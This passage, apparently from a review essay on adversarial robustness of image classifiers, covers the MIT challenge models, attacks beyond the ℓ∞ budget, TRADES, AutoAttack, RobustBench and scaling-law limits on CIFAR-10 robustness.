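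The claims made for the defenses that held up were also modest. The lab reported 46% on CIFAR-10 when others were reporting 80%. Later surveys still single out adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues write that every empirical defense not based on it has eventually been broken. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) also counts it as robust in practice, but notes that it scales poorly to larger models and lowers accuracy on unaltered images. No attack can beat a correct proof, so defenses with proofs also hold up, but the proofs usually cover smaller changes.

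### Is the comparison selective?

Few designers of other defenses invited attacks as the MIT lab did, and attackers chose most of the defenses that were tested. The attackers may have picked ones that looked easy to break, which would make the lab's record look better than it is.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to the 2018 study, because it included every paper that met its criteria. Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defenses in advance and reported all of them, including the ones they had expected to withstand attack. But they picked defenses to illustrate different ideas and skipped near-duplicates, so the failure of all thirteen is not an estimate of how many published defenses would fail. Mądry also co-authored the Tramèr study, so he had an interest in how rivals to his method performed. However, twelve of the thirteen teams confirmed the results, and the DeepMind group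 had no such connection to his lab.

A small team usually spent a limited time attacking each broken defense, while researchers attacked the challenge models for years. If anything, this difference in effort favors the broken defenses. If the challenge models had been as weak as thermometer encoding, somebody would have found out in the first week of the white-box phase.

The objection is strongest for defenses that nobody has attacked. For their benchmark, Carlini and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers and selected 211 that proposed distinct defenses and came with code. After a few hours' work on each, they could run only 46. Most of the others failed because of outdated software or missing instructions. Some of the defenses they couldn't run may be as robust as PGD adversarial training, but no one can easily check. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to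 Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) blame careless evaluation for much of the slow progress on small perturbations.

The MIT lab had published digests of its models in advance, so it could not have changed them undetected. SABRE's designers, by contrast, changed their code after each break and contradicted themselves over time about whether rounding was part of the original defense.

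## What happens when the attacker leaves the rules?

The leaderboards covered changes of at most 0.3 per pixel on MNIST and 8 on CIFAR-10. Researchers also attacked the same models, or close copies, with larger changes and other kinds of changes. The MNIST model lost nearly all its robustness under many of these attacks, and under some it did worse than a network with ordinary training.

### Just past 0.3

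Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on both networks at a range of perturbation budgets. At budgets smaller than the one used in training, accuracy was the same as at the training budget or higher. At larger budgets, the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy declined gradually, while the MNIST network's dropped sharply.

In later tests of the released MNIST model, accuracy fell from 88% at a budget of 0.3 to 50% at 0.34. The extra 0.04 is about ten of the 256 shades in a greyscale image. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) obtained these figures in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* by running many attacks and keeping the smallest successful change for each image. Srinivasan, Marban and colleagues (2018) report in *Robustifying Models Against Adversarial Attacks by Langevin Dynamics* that PGD reduced accuracy to 0.02% at 0.4. The brightness thresholds described earlier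 are a likely cause of this steep drop.

For CIFAR-10, Srinivasan and colleagues report 10.28% accuracy at a budget of 16. That figure is only a rough guide, because they also report 32.86% at a budget of 8, about 11 points below the lowest accuracy any attack recorded in the challenge achieved. Their network or test set probably differed from the challenge's.

A steep drop makes rankings depend on the exact budget. Schott and colleagues built a classifier of their own with a separate generative model for each digit. It turns every pixel black or white, then picks the digit whose model best explains the result. At 0.3 it scored 77%, well behind the lab's 88%, but its accuracy didn't fall to 50% until 0.44. At 0.35 it would have been far ahead. (Its structure makes gradients hard to compute, as Schott and colleagues acknowledge, so its figures may be too high.)

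They also tested a much cruder defense, an ordinary network whose input pixels are rounded to black or white. Its accuracy also fell to 50% at 0.34, so they concluded that the lab's model was not much better than simple rounding. At 0.3, however, the rounding network scored only 64%.

Could the lab have trained for a larger budget? Sharma and Chen tried, using the lab's architecture:

| Budget in training and testing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
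|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 95.5% | 92.7% | 91.1% | 11.35% | 11.35% |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 99.4% | 99.0% | 98.2% | 11.35% | 11.35% |

The 11.35% figure is exactly the share of 1s among the test digits, so these networks evidently classified every image as a 1. At 0.7 the figure was 10.28%, the share of 7s.

At 0.5 and above, no training method could have done better. Take two images $x$ and $z$ of different digits and let $m$ be their average, pixel by pixel. Then

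$$\|x-m\|_\infty=\|z-m\|_\infty=\tfrac12\,\|x-z\|_\infty .$$

If two images show different digits and the budget is at least half the distance between them, an attacker can turn both into $m$, the image halfway between them. The classifier gives $m$ a single answer, which is wrong for at least one of the originals. Two different digits nearly always have some pixel that is white in one and black in the other, so the distance is about 1 and the attacker needs a budget of about 0.5. At 0.5, the attacker can turn every image the same grey, and the classifier can do no better than always naming the most common digit. Mądry and colleagues used this argument against an earlier paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, who had reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 after testing only with FGSM.

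The argument doesn't apply at 0.4. Sharma and Chen consider the failure there understandable because such large changes are plainly visible, but a network can still learn to classify images with visible changes. The generative classifier kept more than half its accuracy at 0.4 under the attacks that Schott and colleagues tried, so the collapse in retraining is more likely a limit of this network and training method than of the task.

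### Changing a few pixels a lot

The ℓ∞ norm is only one way to measure a change. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the pixel changes, the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and ℓ0 counts the pixels that changed. These measures can disagree completely about which of two changes is larger:

| Change to an MNIST image | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel moves by 0.3 | 0.3 | 8.4 | 235 | 784 |
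| Four pixels go from black to white | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The challenge allowed the change in the top row and banned the one below it. Sharma and Chen thought this was backwards. They argued that the rule was unrealistic and held back every attack not designed for the ℓ∞ norm.

To make the point, they attacked the lab's MNIST model with the elastic-net attack, which looks for an image $x'$ that solves

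$$\min_{x'\in[0,1]^{784}}\ c\,f(x')+\beta\,\|x'-x\|_1+\|x'-x\|_2^2 .$$

The term $f$ is small when the network gives a wrong answer by a wide margin. The confidence parameter $\kappa$ sets how wide the margin must be, and $c$ sets the weight of $f$. With $\beta=0$, the attack is the same as an earlier ℓ2 attack by Carlini and Wagner.

The ℓ1 term makes the attack leave most pixels alone. Suppose that raising one pixel by $\delta$ lowers the term $c f$ by $g\delta$. The attack then minimizes $-g\delta+\beta\delta+\delta^2$, and the best choice is

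$$\delta=\max\Big(0,\ \frac{g-\beta}{2}\Big).$$

With $\beta=0.01$, a pixel with $g=0.006$ doesn't move at all, while one with $g=0.21$ moves by 0.10. Without the ℓ1 term, both would move.

Sharma and Chen did not use the target's weights. They built their examples on three ordinarily trained networks with the same architecture and transferred them. They used 1,000 test images and counted any wrong answer as a success:

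| Attack | Success rate | Average ℓ∞ | Average ℓ2 | Average ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, confidence 10 | 4.9% | 0.42 | 1.7 | 23 |
| Elastic-net, confidence 10 | 39.9% | 0.80 | 2.6 | 19 |
| Elastic-net, confidence 30 | 94.5% | 0.97 | 4.2 | 34 |
| Elastic-net, confidence 50 | 99.6% | 1.00 | 5.8 | 58 |
| PGD with a budget of 0.8 | 99.9% | 0.80 | 13.3 | 271 |

Under the contest's rules, the best transfer entry made the secret model misclassify about 7% of images. At its best setting, the elastic-net attack also produced the intended wrong digit 98.5% of the time, compared with 68.5% for PGD.

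These results show convincingly that the model's robustness to transfer attacks depends on the per-pixel limit. The claim that the changes have "minimal visual distortion" has weaker support. Sharma and Chen judged this by eye, from pictures made at confidence 10, where the attack failed on most images. At confidence 30, where it nearly always succeeded, the average ℓ2 distance was 4.2. Mądry and colleagues show MNIST examples with an ℓ2 distance of at most 4 and say that people would misread them too. Both descriptions may be accurate, because two changes of the same ℓ2 size can look different, but neither group reports asking a panel of viewers.

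Sharma and Chen's criticism of the ℓ∞ norm is more convincing. The rules allowed PGD examples at a budget of 0.3, which have obvious noise all over the image, but banned a single white speck that a reader would hardly notice.

Srinivasan and colleagues later ran the elastic-net attack with access to the model's weights and reported that the model's accuracy was 0.01%. That figure means little without knowing how much the images were changed, since this attack has no fixed limit on the size of its changes and could in principle redraw the digit.

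### The claim about ℓ2

The elastic-net attack targeted a property that the lab had not claimed. However, Mądry and colleagues did write in the 2017 text that the MNIST model "retains significant resistance" to changes limited in the ℓ2 norm, with quite good accuracy even at a distance of 4.5. Their evidence came from attacking the model with PGD adapted to that norm.

Schott and colleagues downloaded the model from the challenge page and tested this with attacks that don't use gradients. The most effective was the Boundary Attack, which needs only the model's final answer. It starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, then moves towards the original in small random steps, keeping only those steps after which the answer is still wrong. The table gives accuracy at an ℓ2 limit of 1.5:

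| Attack | Ordinary network | The lab's MNIST model |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer from another network | 14% | 94% |
| DeepFool, a gradient attack | 18% | 91% |
| PGD | 13% | 88% |
| PGD with gradients estimated from the outputs | 37% | 88% |
| Boundary Attack | 21% | 37% |
| Best attack for each image | 8% | 35% |

The median distance to an adversarial example was 1.4, whereas the lab's own curve had implied more than 5. Without the Boundary Attack, the model would have looked far more robust than it is. Even estimating the gradient from small changes in the outputs did not help, perhaps because the loss is flat around the image.

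The brightness thresholds explain why PGD can be fairly reliable under the contest's rules but so misleading here. Under the ℓ∞ rule, a black pixel can't cross a threshold just above 0.3, so changing it is useless and its zero gradient is correct. An ℓ2 limit of 1.5 lets the attacker turn two black pixels completely white, which is useful, but the gradient at black is still zero and gives PGD no signal to change them. Square Attack exposed the same weakness at a limit of 2.5, as described earlier.

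Schott and colleagues conclude that ℓ2 adversarial examples for this model are as small as for undefended networks. In their results, however, it did a little better than an ordinary network, with a median distance of 1.4 against 1.1 and accuracy of 35% against 8%. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares a digit with the training images, did better than both, with a median distance of 1.5 and accuracy of 53%.

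When they counted changed pixels instead, the lab's model was the least robust of the six classifiers they tested. Their attack adds black and white specks to an image until the model misclassifies it, then restores pixels one at a time as long as the mistake remains. The attack had to change a median of four pixels to fool the lab's model and nine to fool the ordinary network. With 12 pixels allowed, accuracy was 0% for the lab's model and 19% for the ordinary one. Without the restoring step, the median was 13.5 pixels for the lab's model and 44 for the ordinary network.

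Adversarial training may have caused this directly. In training, no attack could turn a black pixel white, so a white pixel was always reliable evidence of a pen stroke. A network that learns to rely on single pixels has no protection against an attacker who can change a few of them. Schott and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the first layer, where each active filter depends on only one pixel.

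The lab eventually withdrew its ℓ2 claim, which still appears in the conference version, Madry (2018). The 2019 version says PGD significantly overestimates the model's ℓ2 robustness, citing Schott and colleagues among others. It also adds the lab's own test with the Boundary Attack, which found the model much more brittle. It still describes the model as more robust to ℓ2 attacks than an ordinary network, which agrees with the table above.

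In 2017, the lab said of its own pictures that changes of this size could confuse even a person, which made the model's resistance sound impressive. By 2019, it saw the same fact as a reason for doubt, because a change that large can turn one digit into another, and a model that never changes its answer would then be wrong.

Other researchers continued to rely on gradients. Srinivasan and colleagues tested the lab's model at an ℓ2 limit of 4, almost three times the median distance that Schott and colleagues had found. They reported 85.53% accuracy under their strongest gradient attack and 1.10% under the Boundary Attack, which they ran without the ℓ2 limit.

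On CIFAR-10, unlike on MNIST, the PGD-trained network withstood the Boundary Attack better than an ordinary one, keeping 34.97% accuracy compared with 12.76%. The poor results under other norms may therefore be due in large part to the thresholds, which the lab described only for MNIST.

### Rotations and shifts

Moving a digit one pixel to the left hardly changes how it looks, but it turns some black pixels white and some white ones black, so the ℓ∞ distance can be close to 1, more than three times the budget. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), Engstrom, Tran and colleagues at MIT, including Mądry, measured how such movements affect networks similar to those in the challenges.

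They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction. There are only three numbers to choose, so an attacker can search them exhaustively. Engstrom and colleagues tried 31 angles and 5 shifts along each axis, for a total of 775 versions of every image. They compared this grid with a single random movement, with the worst of ten random movements, and with a 200-step gradient attack on the three numbers:

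| Network | Unaltered | One random | Worst of ten | Gradient attack | Full grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.31% | 94.23% | 73.32% | 79.84% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, PGD-trained | 98.65% | 88.02% | 51.18% | 81.23% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.62% | 60.93% | 20.13% | 62.69% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-trained | 80.21% | 58.33% | 19.38% | 33.24% | 6.02% |

PGD training gave no useful protection against rotations and shifts on either dataset, and it made the MNIST network more vulnerable to shifts. With shifts alone, the PGD-trained MNIST network kept 34.13% accuracy, compared with 89.80% for the ordinary one. Rotations alone affected the two about equally.

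Gradients were a poor guide to the most damaging rotations and shifts. Ten random guesses worked better than 200 gradient steps on all four networks, and on the PGD-trained MNIST network the gradient attack missed nearly everything the grid search found. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift, they found many low peaks and, on MNIST, large flat areas. The lab's conjecture that PGD finds nearly the worst case was about changes to individual pixels, and it evidently doesn't extend to rotations and shifts.

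This weakness is fairly easy to repair. Ordinary training with randomly rotated and shifted images raised accuracy on the full grid to 95.79% on MNIST and 58.90% on CIFAR-10. Training on the worst of ten random movements, a rough version of the lab's own method, raised it to 97.32% and 69.17%. The PGD-trained networks failed mainly because they hadn't been trained on these movements. Combining movements with pixel changes lowered accuracy by roughly the sum of their separate effects, which also suggests that the two kinds of robustness are largely unrelated.

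### Blind spots

An attacker can also leave the per-pixel budget as it is and change the starting image. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, did this by adjusting the contrast and brightness of test images. With pixel values running from −0.5 to 0.5, they replaced each value $x$ with

$$x'=\alpha x+\beta,$$

where $\alpha$ is close to 1 and $\beta$ close to 0. The result is a slightly faded digit, or one on a dark grey background, which people can still read easily. The MNIST networks could too, as their accuracy barely fell. But when Zhang and colleagues ran a standard gradient attack from the adjusted images, they easily found adversarial examples close by.

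They explain this by distance from the training data. Adversarial training protects the area around each training image, and a test image far from all of them may lie in an unprotected "blind spot". They measured each test image's average distance to its nearest neighbours in the training set, using a network's internal features. Images further from the training data were easier to attack. Most MNIST test images were close to the training data, but many CIFAR-10 test images were not, which could be why robustness on CIFAR-10 carried over so poorly from training to test images.

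Zhang and colleagues estimated that about half of the CIFAR-10 test images are in blind spots. The leaderboard already showed that attacks succeed on about half of the test images, so this estimate adds little. The correlation with distance is better evidence, although unusual images may simply be harder to classify.

For the lab's MNIST model, the thresholds suggest a simpler explanation. Take $\alpha=0.9$ and $\beta=0.05$, and suppose a threshold lies at 0.31 on the usual scale from 0 to 1 (the numbers are invented). The adjustment raises a black pixel from 0 to 0.1, which is still below the threshold, so the network classifies the digit as before. But an attacker who then adds 0.3 raises the pixel to 0.4, above the threshold. Measured from the original image, this is an attack with a budget of 0.4, and the model has almost no accuracy against attacks that large. Zhang and colleagues also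 found blind spots in networks trained with provable defenses, so thresholds can fully explain the blind spots only if those networks learned something similar.

### When the right answer changes

All of the attacks so far try to change the model's answer while the correct answer stays the same. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied the reverse, an invariance attack, which makes a small change that leads people to see a different digit or object while the model gives the same answer. They attacked leading adversarially trained models and models with proofs of robustness, and produced small changes that altered the class according to human labelers but left the models' answers the same, in some cases provably.

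The contest could not detect this failure, because it scored every altered image against the original label. Suppose an attacker stays within the budget but closes the open top of a handwritten 4 with a grey stroke, so that people read it as a 9. The contest would credit a model for still answering "4" and penalise it for answering "9", as a person would. If an image has such a neighbour, a proof that the model's answer never changes within the budget also proves that the model is wrong about the neighbour.

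This casts doubt on 0.3 as a target for MNIST. The budget is usually defended with Goodfellow and colleagues' observation that people can read digits under changes of about that size, but the changes they looked at were designed to confuse a network and look like noise to a person. A change of the same size designed to look like a pen stroke can make a digit much harder for people to read. To the extent that such changes fit within 0.3, perfect robust accuracy is the wrong goal, and some of the secret model's 88% accuracy under attack may come from keeping the original label on images that people would no longer read that way.

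Tramèr and colleagues argue that there is a tradeoff between the two failures, and that defenses against ordinary adversarial examples reduce accuracy under invariance attacks. A larger training budget forces the model to give the same answer across a larger region around each image, and that region is more likely to include images of something else. The researchers trace the problem to features in standard datasets that predict the label but are too hard to change. A network that relies on such a feature can score well yet keep the same answer after the details that people go by have changed. So even if training an MNIST model with a budget of 0.4 had worked, it might have made the model less accurate under invariance attacks.

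The concern is probably much smaller on CIFAR-10. A change of 8 on a scale of 255 is hard to see and seems very unlikely to turn a picture of a truck into one of an airplane.

### What the lab had claimed

An obvious reply is that most of these attacks don't contradict anything the lab claimed. The lab defined the permitted changes before it trained anything, and Mądry and colleagues wrote that they focused on ℓ∞ attacks and that "more comprehensive notions of perceptual similarity" were important future work. Zhang and colleagues concede that adversarial training isn't designed to resist their attack. A precise limit is also practical in a contest, because a script can check whether any pixel changed by more than 0.3 but not whether two pictures look the same to a person.

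The reply works for the elastic-net attack, the rotations and the blind spots, because none of them makes the leaderboard figures wrong. It doesn't work for the ℓ2 claim, which the lab made itself and later corrected. It also doesn't work for invariance attacks that stay within the budget, because they target the assumption that no change within the budget alters the correct answer.

Robustness under the ℓ∞ norm offers little assurance to anyone who wants to use such a model, because a real attacker has no reason to respect that norm and a camera can tilt without any attacker. Schott and colleagues proposed a stricter standard, under which MNIST counts as solved only when a model reaches 99% accuracy and its adversarial examples look ambiguous to people. The lab's model fell well short of that standard, since its adversarial examples were clearly visible but made little sense as digits. It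 also assigned digits, with over 90% confidence, to patterns that Schott and colleagues had generated from random noise.

Training against several kinds of change at once usually adds 5 to 10 percentage points of error compared with training against each kind alone. The result is worse on MNIST because networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks tend to mask their gradients for other norms, which weakens the ℓ1 and ℓ2 examples they need for training.

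The CIFAR-10 benchmark MultiRobustBench tests how far robustness extends beyond the attacks used in training. It runs nine attacks at 20 strengths each, for a total of 180 settings, compared with one in the challenge. The attacks include changes bounded in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, elastic distortions, shifts in colour and changes to the data inside a JPEG file. One leaderboard ranks defenses by their average result and another by their worst. Both list the share of the attacks that each defense saw in training, so that readers can distinguish a network that generalizes from one trained on nearly everything in the test.

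## Did the format last, and how robust are models now?

Madry's lab hoped that researchers would release later defenses the same way, with a public model, a fixed limit on perturbation size and an open invitation to attack it. The clearest example of a defense released this way is TRADES, a 2019 variant of adversarial training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues, who designed it, published one trained network for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, each with its own leaderboard.

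### TRADES

The lab had trained only on attacked images. TRADES splits the objective in two:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E\Big[L\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second penalizes any difference between the network's outputs on an attacked image and on the original, regardless of the correct label. The constant $\beta$, usually between 1 and 10, sets the balance between the two terms. A larger $\beta$ makes the network more robust but less accurate on unaltered images.

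TRADES looks much like adversarial logit pairing, which collapsed under longer attacks. One difference is that the training attack in TRADES maximizes the penalty itself, while the one in logit pairing aimed for a chosen wrong class. Zhang and colleagues also point to the choice of $L$. Their theory requires that minimizing $L$ also minimize classification errors, which is true of cross-entropy but not of the squared distance used in logit pairing. TRADES had already won the robust-model track of a 2018 contest with 1,995 submissions, where attackers needed changes 11.41% larger on average to fool it than to fool the runner-up.

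The rules were simpler than the lab's. The weights were public, so there was no transfer phase. Attackers downloaded the 10,000 test images, altered them, and ran the scoring script themselves. The perturbation budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.031 (about 7.9 on the 0–255 scale) on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Date | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1,000 steps (opening entry) | – | 56.43% | 95.60% |
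| Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) | June 2019 | 53.44% | 93.33% |
| MultiTargeted | October 2019 | 53.07% | – |
| PGD with diversified starts | February 2020 | 53.01% | – |
| Square Attack | March 2020 | – | 92.58% |
| EWR-PGD | September 2020 | 52.95% | 92.52% |
| CAA | December 2020 | 52.94% | – |
| EWR-PGD, second entry | December 2020 | 52.92% | 92.47% |
| ITA | August 2021 | 53.85% | 92.46% |

These leaderboards changed much as the lab's had. On CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues took first place with MultiTargeted, which cut the model's accuracy to 3.36 points below the opening entry's result. All later attacks combined fooled the model on only 15 more images. The TRADES model was about nine points more accurate under attack than the lab's CIFAR-10 model, though at a very slightly smaller perturbation budget.

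By 2021, researchers routinely tested new attacks on these two pairs of models. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues thought two pairs were too few. Some attacks might already have been overfitted to them, and only 0.03 points separated first and second place on the lab's CIFAR-10 leaderboard. That is a difference of three images on one network, which is weak evidence that one attack is better in general.

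Other attempts to collect attacks also had problems. A site called RobustML listed claims about many defenses beside outside evaluations, but it ran no attacks of its own, and volunteers submitted too few evaluations. Another leaderboard tested many models with a single attack, RayS, which uses only a model's predicted label. The accuracy it measured under attack was often higher than the models' designers had reported.

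### AutoAttack

What largely replaced the open invitation was a program. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, wanted a test that needed no tuning, because badly chosen settings had spoiled so many evaluations. Their program, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in a fixed order:

1. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, with one run of 100 steps.
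2. Auto-PGD on a rescaled margin loss, with 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
3. FAB, with 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
4. Square Attack, with one run of 5,000 queries.

Each attack runs only on images that survived the earlier ones, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all four.

Auto-PGD is PGD with an automatic step size. Its first steps are twice the budget, large enough to cross the whole permitted region. In a 100-step run, it checks its progress at shrinking intervals, after steps 22, 41, 57, 70 and so on. If fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the highest loss found has stopped rising, it halves the step size and returns to the image with the highest loss so far.

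The rescaled loss, like FAB, is unaffected by the scale of the logits, which defensive distillation had relied on. In its basic form it is

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_y$ is the correct class's logit and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. Suppose the three highest logits are 12, 9 and 4, with the correct class in front. The loss is $-3/8$, and it is still $-3/8$ if a defender multiplies every logit by 100.

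Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. For 48 of them, accuracy under attack was lower than the designers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defense, but not as a definitive one.

The challenge models show how good that minimum is:

| Model | AutoAttack | Best attack known |
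|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 challenge | 44.04% | 44.00% |
| MNIST challenge | 88.50% | 88.00% |

On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack came within one image of MultiTargeted's leaderboard score of 44.03%. It used about 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries for each image the model still classified correctly, while MultiTargeted had used 200,000 gradient computations. On MNIST, AutoAttack failed on at least 50 images where other attacks had succeeded. Nearly all of its success there came from Square Attack, which reduced accuracy to 88.56% by itself. None of the three gradient attacks got accuracy below 90.57%, as one would expect from a model that masks its gradients.

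### A ranking with a fixed test

RobustBench, which Croce and colleagues launched in 2020, ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Designers submit a model with a public paper, and the maintainers run AutoAttack on it instead of waiting for attackers. They also accept results from adaptive attacks and list each model's lowest accuracy under any attack.

The ranking excludes classifiers that generally have zero gradients, behave randomly, or run an optimization loop on each image. Many of the defenses that failed after 2017 belong to at least one of these groups. Croce and colleagues concede that the rule could discourage some research, but they knew of no standard test that works on such models.

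The main gain is that models can be compared, because each is tested with the same attacks and settings. The results are also repeatable. When Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on one CIFAR-10 network with four random seeds, its accuracy varied by about two images in 10,000.

The loss is that nobody has to think about how a particular defense works. Three entries on RobustBench add a component to a network that was already robust, and AutoAttack overrated all three:

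| Component added | Original network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the top-ranked network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Stable neural ODE | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Each component seems to make the network more robust under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the component leaves the network with less accuracy than it had before the component was added. For MeanSparse, the adapted attack was Auto-PGD with a substitute gradient, the same method that defeated rounding in 2018. Ranking models by the AutoAttack column alone therefore gives the wrong order. Bunzel (2026) used that column in *VanillaBench* and named MeanSparse the most robust CIFAR-10 model.

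AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks, since this suggests gradient masking. Croce and colleagues added the warning after testing a k-Winners-Take-All network, whose accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when they ran Square Attack with 30 restarts. The warning catches only some failures. Of the three models in the table, RobustBench marks AutoAttack's result as potentially unreliable for the neural ODE but not for either MeanSparse model.

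Few people have taken up the invitation to do better. In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 ranking had 98 defended models. AutoAttack gave the lowest listed accuracy for 82 of them. For another 12, the designers' original evaluation gave a lower figure, by at most 0.37 points. Some other attack lowered the score for the remaining four: the three in the table and the k-Winners-Take-All network.

### What the test costs

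AutoAttack is slowest on the most robust models, because they leave more images for its later attacks and are also very large. In the longer version of *RobustBench* (2020), Croce and colleagues report that it takes 11.8 hours on one V100 graphics processor for a mid-sized CIFAR-10 network. Pan, Wu and colleagues report 114.6 and 177.0 hours on the same hardware for the two leading models of 2024, in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025), which proposes an attack that needs less computation.

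Pan and colleagues' attack works in blocks of 30 steps and halves the step size after each block. For the first ten steps of a block, it lets the image exceed the perturbation limit by one step size. It then brings the image back within the limit, and only images within the limit count. A search that is stuck at the edge of the permitted region can therefore get past that point by temporarily leaving the region. In tests on 105 models, the attack reduced accuracy further than AutoAttack did on 95, with about a sixteenth of the gradient computations.

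The improvements are small. On the top CIFAR-10 model, accuracy fell from 73.71% to 73.59%, or 12 images. But they show that a fixed test can miss the same images every time. On another network, the new attack fooled the model on 18 images where AutoAttack had failed. Pan and colleagues reran AutoAttack on those 18 with 100 random seeds, and it failed every time on 10 of the images.

RobustBench still listed 73.71% for the top model in April 2026, more than a year after Pan and colleagues published their result. However, researchers have started to use both AutoAttack and the newer attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) evaluates its networks with both.

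### Where CIFAR-10 stands

The CIFAR-10 challenge model now ranks 79th of the 98. These entries trace the progress since then, all at a budget of 8 except TRADES:

| Year | Network | Added training images | Unaltered | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | challenge model, WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES, WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | real, unlabelled | 89.69% | 59.53% |
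| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | real | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

(In the names of the networks, the first number is the depth in layers and the second the width.)

Data made the largest difference. The 2017 network had resisted PGD on all its training photographs but only half of the test photographs, so it lacked training examples rather than capacity. In 2020, Sven Gowal and other DeepMind researchers trained networks that help separate the effects of data and capacity. With the standard 50,000 training images, going from WideResNet-34-20 to the larger WideResNet-70-16 raised accuracy under attack from 56.82% to 57.14%. Adding real photographs to the larger network's training set raised it to 65.87%.

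Generative models then supplied almost unlimited images. Trained on 100 million of them, a small 18-layer network reached 58.50%, over 14 points more than the lab's much wider network.

The training method has changed only modestly. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the current leader with the TRADES objective at $\beta=5$, on examples from 10 PGD steps of size 2, where the lab had used 7 steps of the same size. But they trained on 500 million samples, compared with roughly ten million in the lab's schedule.

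Fast adversarial training has also improved. The lab's FGSM-trained networks had zero accuracy under PGD, a collapse now called catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* started from a fast method that still collapsed this way in half its runs. With a safeguard added, none of four runs collapsed, and an 18-layer network kept 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack.

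Making a model robust still lowers its accuracy on unaltered test images. Bunzel found that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65% on these images, compared with 99.50% for the best ordinary classifier. He also found that the ranking included no models from after 2024.

### Is there a ceiling?

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far the same recipe could go. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on synthetic datasets of different sizes and qualities. They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images. For synthetic images as good as real ones, it is

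$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. A larger network shrinks the first fraction and more data shrinks the other. Nothing shrinks $E$, so the formula has a built-in limit.

The fit implied that earlier record-holders had been too large for the amount of data they trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore trained a network with 79 million weights, using as much computing as the previous leader they compared against, which had 267 million. The smaller network scored 71.59%, against 70.69% for the larger one.

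The long-range forecast was that accuracy under attack would level off at around 90%, even with unlimited computing and perfect synthetic data. Reaching human level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times the number used to train the current leading model. This is a very long extrapolation, and it holds for one family of networks and one way of training them. A better method could change the constants in the forecast.

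To see whether the limit came from the networks or from the task, three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the leading model. They named the correct class for about 64% of them. Assuming they would have recognized all the other test images, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, almost exactly where the formula levels off.

Bartoldson and colleagues used the three people's answers and GPT-4's to class 727 of these pictures as invalid, meaning that they no longer matched their labels. On 39% of those, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. A change of 8 on a scale of 255 is hard to see in most photographs, but CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and earlier work had found that attacks on robust networks fool people more readily than attacks on ordinary ones. Without the invalid images, the leading model's accuracy rises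 to 79.49%.

The match at 90% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the panel had only three people. According to the reported figures, they also misread more than a tenth of the same images before any attack, so some of the images were hard to begin with. The attack was also designed to fool a network, and one designed to fool people might well push human accuracy lower. Still, a perfect score probably isn't a sensible target for this benchmark, and part of the remaining gap comes from the labels.

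### MNIST and training for proofs

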